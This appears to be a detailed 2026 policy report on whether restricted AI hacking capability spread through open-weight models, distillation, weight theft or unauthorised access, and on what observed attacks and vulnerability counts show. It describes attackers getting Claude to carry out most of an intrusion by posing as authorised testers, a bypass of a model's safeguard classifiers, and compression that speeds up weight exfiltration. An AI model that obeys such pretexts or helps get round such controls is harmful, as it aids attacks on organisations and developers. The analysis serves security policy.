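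Pro's 17.8% on ExploitGym matches Mythos Preview's score in April, but Pro probably had more time. Mythos Preview had two hours. Xiaomi's figure for Fable 5 is the same as the one Z.ai gives for a six-hour limit, which suggests that Xiaomi also used six hours.

The $2.6 million also covers only the final stage of training, reinforcement learning. Xiaomi reports that its previous generation scored 19.0% on DeepSWE, a coding test, while the new Pro model scored 58.4% when reinforcement learning began and 72.6% when it ended. About three-quarters of the improvement came from earlier work on the model. Xiaomi does not give the same breakdown for hacking, so it would be a mistake to credit all the cyber gains to the final stage.

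### Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill

Moonshot AI tried to train a strong general model without making it equally strong at hacking. As it scaled up post-training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in the data for mid-training (a broad stage before reinforcement learning) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It announced the cuts in October, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

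The company then compared versions trained with and without the security data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code despite the usual defences. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released version 81%, compared with 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

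The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the skill evidently came from general training or from what the base model had already learned. Anthropic similarly says that Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged from improvements in coding and reasoning.

Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. If the test was that size, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed, which could easily be chance. The reduction would be more credible if the test were several times as large, but it would still be modest. AISI judged the released version comparable to Mythos 5 on whole attacks.

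Removing data has worked better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous biology out of the data used for models' initial, general training, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. But the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Even thorough filtering may not last. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked selectively in protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

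Filtering training data is probably harder for hacking. A developer can leave out facts about dangerous viruses and still have a good coding assistant, but an exploit writer and an ordinary programmer both need to understand memory, debuggers and other people's code. Moonshot also removed the data only after the base model's first training. AISI notes that fine-tuning can often undo protections from post-training with little computing, while undoing a filter on the original data often takes much more.

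Nobody appears to have published a test of how much it would cost to restore what Moonshot removed by fine-tuning. Researchers could train the released model on public security tasks and record its exploit score at each level of spending, until it reached 90.5% or stopped improving. They should also train the unfiltered version in the same way, to separate recovered skill from new skill. The amount to recover is small, so a laboratory could probably do the work, but an attacker would have little reason to pay for it if DeepSeek's model already scores 85.7%.

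### Who could afford it

A small group can fine-tune a model with tens of billions of parameters. Li and colleagues did so under what they call severe funding constraints. Besides the computing, they had to build and check the environments, and they discarded a first round of data because of errors in how they had recorded it. Checking the attempts cost substantially more than generating them, because only the strongest available model could reliably judge whether an apparent success was genuine.

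The open-weight models closest in capability to the restricted ones are much larger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Kimi's weights alone would fill almost three terabytes of memory, and training needs more than that. Xiaomi used thousands of chips in a single training run for a model about a third of Kimi's size. A state or a large company could do the same, but a criminal gang would find it far simpler to use a published model as it is.

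That division may not last, because the slow, expensive preparation is becoming public. Xiaomi has released its training environments and software along with a 9-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues plan to publish their records of attempts. A later group could skip much of that preparation, but it would still need a base model that sometimes builds working exploits.

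## Reported theft of weights, outputs and access

Theft of a restricted model can mean stolen weights, stolen outputs or unauthorised access. Stolen weights give the thief the whole model permanently, without the need for a base model or a training run. Stolen outputs are only the model's answers, and the thief still has to train another model on them to get an imitation. Unauthorised access lets an outsider use the real model through the developer's service until somebody notices and shuts them out. The public evidence is uneven. US companies and agencies have made detailed accusations about stolen outputs, journalists have reported one well-supported case of unauthorised access to Mythos, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading laboratory.

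### The record on stolen weights

As of early December 2026, the known leaks of weights involved models that developers had already shared with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly online. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Glasswing partners could not leak Mythos in this way because they send requests to the model and do not receive its weights.

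In early 2023, a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems that held the company's models. The New York Times first reported the breach more than a year later. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

The lack of a confirmed theft is good evidence that no stolen frontier model is circulating openly, because many people would have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence that no government has a copy, because an intelligence service would keep the theft secret and the victim might not detect or disclose it.

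### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection by the kind of attacker that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
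| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, many of which target people or buildings instead of software. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach security level 5.

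Laboratories seldom rate themselves on RAND's scale, but some of their standards are easy to compare with it. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a security standard meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders. It did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, so it came close to level 3 but did not fully meet it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that reached its first threshold for dangerous cyber ability. Both companies may have tightened their security since then.

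If these standards work as intended, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal a restricted model's weights, while a determined state might succeed and would probably keep the model to itself.

### What a thief needs to run a copy

Anthropic has not published Mythos's size, but Kimi K3's can stand in for it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), as Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An NVIDIA H200, a specialised chip for running large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the weights.

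Ten chips would leave only 10 gigabytes of working memory, which the model needs to store what it has read and done so far. A long attack can use a lot of this memory. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, which would leave about 850 gigabytes free.

Mythos may well be larger. In April, Nathan Lambert guessed on Interconnects that leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had 3 to 5 trillion parameters and that Mythos might have about twice as many. His estimate of $10,000 a day was for running an 8-trillion-parameter model on about 100 H100s, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Those chips could hold the weights at one byte per parameter. Storing them at 4 bits would halve the space, possibly with some loss of quality. The table uses his implied price of $100 per chip per day, although newer chips may cost more.

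| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | Fewest 141-gigabyte chips | Chips in full servers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 16 | $1,600 |
| 8 trillion (a guess for Mythos) | 4 terabytes | 29 | 32 | $3,200 |

This rules out a hobbyist with a home computer. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller model would need 44 of them. Buying 16 data-centre chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $480,000, which would deter many criminals too. Renting them for a week would cost about $11,000, which a ransomware gang could easily pay. However, the thief would have to put the stolen file on the machines of another company, which may check its customers' identities.

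Expertise is a bigger obstacle than money. Lambert points out that a model like Mythos also depends on a harness and on software for running it across many chips, and that Anthropic has probably developed its own. Someone who copied only the weights would have to rebuild that software without the instructions that come with a published model, which other companies will often run for a fee.

Large weights are also harder to steal if a laboratory limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying 1.4 terabytes would take 140 days, during which the laboratory might detect the theft. But compression designed for theft can shrink a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would reduce the time to between one and nine days.

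By December, a criminal had less reason to steal a restricted model, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Martin reports a cost of $42 per successful run, so one day's rent for two servers would pay for about 38 successful runs. Theft would still make sense for someone who wanted a restricted model's skill at building exploits, or a newer model that no open-weight model had yet matched.

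### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

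| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe rewording |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use and coordination of tools |

The simplest way for a developer to use such answers is to train a model to imitate them. The developer can also have Claude write thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning or, as Anthropic believes DeepSeek did, have Claude score another model's attempts. Both of these uses pass on some of Claude's judgement without copying its answers word for word.

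Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, partly from technical data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but outsiders cannot check the logs behind them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

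Other American companies reported similar activity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a memo in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Google's threat researchers documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said they had increased over the previous year.

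In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That total, about 640,000 a day, exceeds that of the three earlier campaigns combined. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

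In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024. The advisory said Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

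A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

The advisory also suggests that developers subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers too, with no way of knowing. Someone using a model to repair software could end up with a faulty repair.

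### How much distillation explains

The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes what it spent on data obtained this way. The number of exchanges shows how much material the companies collected, but it is weak evidence of how much that material improved their models.

People who want stronger action against distillation acknowledge this problem. Just Security says that the gain from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure and probably varies by skill and company. Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of the training data, and they do not always improve the new model. Lambert thinks distillation helps open-weight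 models on important benchmarks, though not necessarily by much.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that an April memo from Kratsios said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The match could be only apparent, since imitation might raise scores on familiar tests more than ability on hard new tasks. Kimi K3 fitted that pattern in July, when it was far behind on exploit-building, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Mythos 5 on networks AISI had newly built.

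The timing also limits how much Moonshot's alleged use of Fable could explain. Anthropic had to switch Fable off for much of June, so the model was on sale for only about 19 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a company could collect 12 million exchanges in that time, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training. But the initial training of a model as large as Kimi K3 had almost certainly begun before Fable came out.

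The agencies did not name Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro did slightly better on ExploitGym than GLM-5.3, from the accused company Z.ai. This suggests that a company can reach that level without a campaign of the kind the agencies describe, but the evidence is weak because Xiaomi may have trained on other models' answers without attracting attention.

### Whether any hacking skill was copied

No published evidence shows that these campaigns transferred hacking skill. Cybersecurity is not among the skills that Anthropic says the three companies sought, or among those that CyberScoop reports from the September advisory.

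The campaigns Anthropic described in February and June also could not have copied Mythos through a public service. The first three took place before Mythos Preview existed, and the Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable went on sale. Anthropic instead claims in its letter that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's level sooner. That could be true even if the Chinese companies copied only weaker models, because a better general model is a better starting point for cyber training.

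Fable provided a more direct route to Mythos's abilities because the two models have the same weights. But unless they got past the classifiers, someone who asked Fable thousands of questions about exploits would mostly have collected answers from Opus 4.8, the much weaker model that answers cyber requests in Fable's place.

Distillation can transfer hacking skill when the training data include hacking. It partly did so for the Qwen models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, though these remained poor at building exploits. If each of their 164,269 training records took 100 exchanges to produce, the full set took about 16 million, roughly the number in Anthropic's February report. A campaign of that size could therefore have collected a substantial set of hacking data if the company behind it had requested such material.

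An indirect transfer is more plausible. The campaigns concentrated on coding and on working as an agent, and hacking depends on both. Lambert guessed in April that a model could gain most of Mythos's cybersecurity knowledge by becoming superhuman at coding. Moonshot also tried to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at exploiting flaws, but most of it remained. So if Claude's answers improved the Kimi models' coding, they probably improved their hacking too, even if nobody had asked Claude about an exploit.

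Researchers could measure this effect by training two copies of the same model, one with the disputed answers and one with an equal amount of other coding data, and comparing their scores on ExploitBench. The accused companies have the data to do this. If Anthropic kept records of the exchanges, it could run an approximate version by training an open-weight model on them. The result would be much more informative than another count of accounts.

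### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that one member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but it does not appear to have published the outcome.

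The case is good evidence that vetted access can leak, because the leak took less than a day. It is not evidence of harm, although the only public account of what the group did with the model comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source. Anthropic's monitoring may have been slow to detect the access, since the company said it was investigating a report and not something it had detected itself, but a brief press statement is not enough to establish this.

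An outsider with a partner's access can build many exploits in two weeks, since Mythos Preview can build several in half a day. The outsider might also meet few refusals, because Anthropic monitored partners' requests without blocking them. Closing the account would stop further use, but any exploits the outsider had saved would keep working until the software's makers fixed the flaws and users installed the updates.

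The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 300, it is 95%. More partners can repair more software, but make an eventual leak close to certain. Limiting what each partner can do reduces the damage. For example, a stolen login to Claude Security would be less useful for building exploits, because that product only scans code.

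### The June order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive under export controls that made it switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive barred foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic kept selling its weaker models.

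Officials gave a bypass of Fable's safeguards as their reason. Amazon had warned the government about the bypass, according to a person close to the White House cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said the bypass worked only in one narrow case.

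Albergotti reported a second reason, citing one unnamed source who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group or how. Fortune (2026) summarised the report differently, saying the group was suspected of using the bypass Amazon had found. The bypass would have required only an ordinary Fable account, while direct access to Mythos would have meant a failure of vetting. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion is unconfirmed, and the government has not published any evidence for it.

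The order lasted 18 days. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and Fable was returning worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A ban based on nationality works only if the company knows who its users are. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China when it found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a foreign user with a false identity or an American's login would have looked like a permitted customer. Switching the models off completely stopped such users, but it also stopped the defenders and could not recover any answers or exploits that somebody had already saved.

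As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to give the government its frontier models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In June, the government and Anthropic had agreed that a bypass existed but had no shared way to judge how much of Mythos's ability it unlocked.

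## Attacks and repairs observed since April 2026

In June, Anthropic and the government could argue only about what an attacker might do with a bypass, but by December there were eight months of real attacks to examine. If attackers had gained Mythos-level skill by any route, they should be using more zero-days (flaws exploited before the software's maker releases a fix) and turning published fixes into exploits faster. Ordinary break-ins are weak evidence either way, because people were already using older models for those.

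OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public in April, with safeguards. Z.ai did not publish GLM-5.3's weights until late August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November. Much of the evidence on attacks therefore comes from months when the only models near Mythos's level were controlled by companies that could refuse requests and keep logs.

### AI-assisted attacks before Mythos

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers relied mostly on standard tools that anyone can download, and they got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm running authorised tests. Anthropic knew which model they used because the requests went through its own service, but outside investigators rarely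 have such good evidence.

The security company Trend Micro describes a group that broke into six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Leaked conversations show that an AI agent helped the group at every stage, from getting in to moving between machines. The low-skilled hacker in Uren's account left his working files on a machine he had broken into. OALABS Research received a copy and found that he had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

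None of these attackers needed Mythos. Similar break-ins would have continued after April even if the restriction had worked perfectly.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had stolen login details and other data from an unnamed Asian government. Taiwan confirmed the next day that it had been a target (Al-Monitor, 2026). Dream had recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves over about four days in early July. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation later targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, although the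 newsletter Exploring ChatGPT describes that stage as reconnaissance.

The Financial Times called the attackers suspected China-linked hackers, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has named anyone. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the digital ministry said it had determined the origin of the attacks but did not disclose it.

The model the attackers used is also unknown. Dream identified two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, but these are harnesses, which can run on either closed or open-weight models. Axios and others described the attack as the work of open-source agents because of these platforms. If the attackers used an open-weight model, it was probably no better than GLM-5.2, because Kimi K3 did not come out until 16 July.

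The reported results did not obviously require Mythos-level skill. The group in Mexico had also broken into several government bodies within days, using an older agent. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, which covers seven attacks of this kind, cites a Dream executive who called the agents' autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government. If that is right, the main advance was that the attackers had to do less themselves. A better harness could explain that as well as a better model.

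### A zero-day that criminals built with AI

An earlier case looks more like what you would expect if Mythos's abilities had spread. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing servers. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

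Google inferred the use of AI with high confidence from the code's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. It did not identify the model but ruled out Mythos and Google's Gemini.

The exploit was probably much easier to build than the ones that set Mythos apart. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the second check. An attacker who noticed the exception needed a valid password but did not have to take control of the program's memory. A model well below Mythos's level could plausibly have found such a flaw, so the case is better evidence that criminals want AI-built zero-days than that they have a model like Mythos.

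The same Google report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. For published flaws like these, an attacker can make up for a weaker model with many cheap attempts.

### Black October

So many serious flaws and break-ins came to light around 21 and 22 October that people began to speak of "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written summary of a newsletter, lists about a dozen, which have little in common. Someone released a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, with a password stealer inside. eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for websites' identities, had used trivially weak secret keys, including the number 4. A researcher said Claude had broken them in a single request, but keys that weak can be broken without a restricted model.

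The most widely reported case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. Silcock (2026) writes in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security teams used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build exploits for them. The discoverers were defenders, and neither model is Anthropic's. A paid audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers left it unrepaired because they had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and knew of nobody who could turn it into a working exploit.

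Attackers were using the flaws before the official fix came out, but they had leaked information to work from. News of the flaws got out early, one of the two teams released a video of the exploit in action, and another company published its own fixes about six hours too soon. Someone who started from those leaks needed much less skill than the discoverers. Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment makes it plausible that GLM-5.3 could have turned the leaks into a working exploit, but nobody appears to have shown which model the attackers used, if any. Silcock, who is not a security specialist, also cites critics who think the danger was exaggerated because some AI-written exploits assume that the attacker can already run code on the server.

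Reports differ on whether another October attack succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers exploited a maximum-severity flaw in the code-hosting software GitLab to attack Alpine Linux. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes it as an attempt. Alpine Linux rebuilt its server and then found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. Administrators who upgraded only GitLab could therefore have remained exposed.

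Microsoft blamed a break-in at the software company ConnectWise on Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. According to Le Fil IA, the group used an open-source agent framework called ARTEX to attack Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making about 2,900 login attempts a minute. It sometimes gained high-level access in less than three hours. Mass login attempts are an old technique and do not require building exploits.

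### The theft from Binance

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element. He said the other steps needed no AI.

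If Segal is right, attackers can steal billions without a model anywhere near Mythos's level, so the size of a loss is a poor measure of the skill behind it. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for so long that another theft is weak evidence of a new danger.

### What the counts show

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so the total number of flaws that attackers exploit is a useful check. Google Threat Intelligence Group and the security company VulnCheck both publish counts. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), and its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the first half of 2026. The table converts both organisations'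 totals to monthly averages.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 | Google, to August |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 | Google, to August |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 | Google, to August |
| Newly exploited flaws per month | 74 | 83 | VulnCheck, to June |
| Exploited on or before the day of publication, per month | 21 | 19 | VulnCheck, to June |
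| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days | VulnCheck, to June |

VulnCheck's totals are larger because it counts many attacks that Google leaves out. A third of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's list are in website software, largely WordPress plugins. Compared with 2025, exploitation rose about 12% in VulnCheck's figures and about 70% in Google's. The two extra months in Google's data may explain part of the difference.

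Zero-day use changed little until late summer. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August. Excluding August, the 2026 average was about 9.4 a month, not far above the 8 a month in 2025. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, which rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements.

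This fits the view of security writer Adrian Sanabria, who argued in mid-September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that opportunistic attackers rarely need new flaws, because years-old flaws still get them in and they avoid extra work unless forced. Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use. Google's August figure, published two weeks later, is the main evidence against that, though it covers only one month. GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have caused the jump, since Z.ai did not publish its weights until the end of that month.

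Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once a model can carry out a whole attack cheaply and reliably. If so, the figures up to August are a poor guide to what will happen now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A steady share of a growing total

The number of vulnerabilities published each month more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck still estimated that about 1.4% were exploited, according to the French site Clubic. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, for example from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000.

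A steady share would imply an even sharper rise in the second half of 2026. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, or 83 a month. For the total to reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 900 more in four and a half months, or 200 a month. But the 1.4% may be the first-half figure repeated, in which case it is not evidence about the autumn.

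Garrity reports that newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. The share therefore fell from about 1.8% to 1.4%. This doesn't mean software became safer, because if AI tools find thousands of obscure flaws that nobody attacks, the percentage falls even when attackers do as much damage as before.

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found by AI tools in Garrity's data, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall share. One of the 14, discovered by an AI research agent, was in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Six groups of attackers were exploiting it within seven days of publication. This was in February, so fast exploitation began before Mythos.

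Garrity concludes that AI's effect on exploitation has been "real but modest" and that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm, which is a fair reading of the figures to June. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw is published, so the count for that period may still rise.

### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had gone further than in April, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights. He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same capability threshold, yet more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, there was little public sign that much had changed. He thought a leak of Mythos would have caused more incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in danger.

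On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

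Lambert's argument depends on treating GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so a quiet month after its release is weaker evidence about Mythos than he suggests. A month is also short compared with the delays in VulnCheck's data, where half of newly exploited flaws took more than 80 days to go from publication to known exploitation. If attacks with GLM-5.3 come to light at a similar pace, many of the early ones would still have been unknown at the end of October.

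Defenders had been using strong models to find and fix flaws for almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done. Few attacks in September could therefore mean that the danger was always small, or that the delay helped.

### What Glasswing got fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures in the table come from Garrity's half-year report and from Transformer. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the number of flaws still waiting with maintainers in November.

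| | Late May | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | about 1,500 | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more flaws as fixed. VulnCheck argues that the project is overwhelming maintainers with findings of little value. By November, Anthropic had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

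The ledger probably understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, and leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger from late May until early September, so it may be slow to record fixes. VulnCheck counts 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed. Developers usually publish a vulnerability when a fix is ready, so the number of repairs could be closer to 442, though some of those credits may come from work that the ledger doesn't cover.

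Attackers had exploited two of the 442, compared with about six expected at the overall rate of 1.4%. This is weakly encouraging, but many of the flaws are recent, and attackers may not have had time to exploit them.

Anthropic says the main obstacle is human review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two more years to review. The new service lets open-source projects sign up for free scans. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of checking reports from Anthropic to the projects' maintainers.

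### Repairs by other defenders

Large companies can repair flaws much faster. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. This is strong evidence that AI helps defenders. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but it also has MDASH and other companies' models. Without a breakdown by model, the October total is only weak evidence that restricting Mythos helped them.

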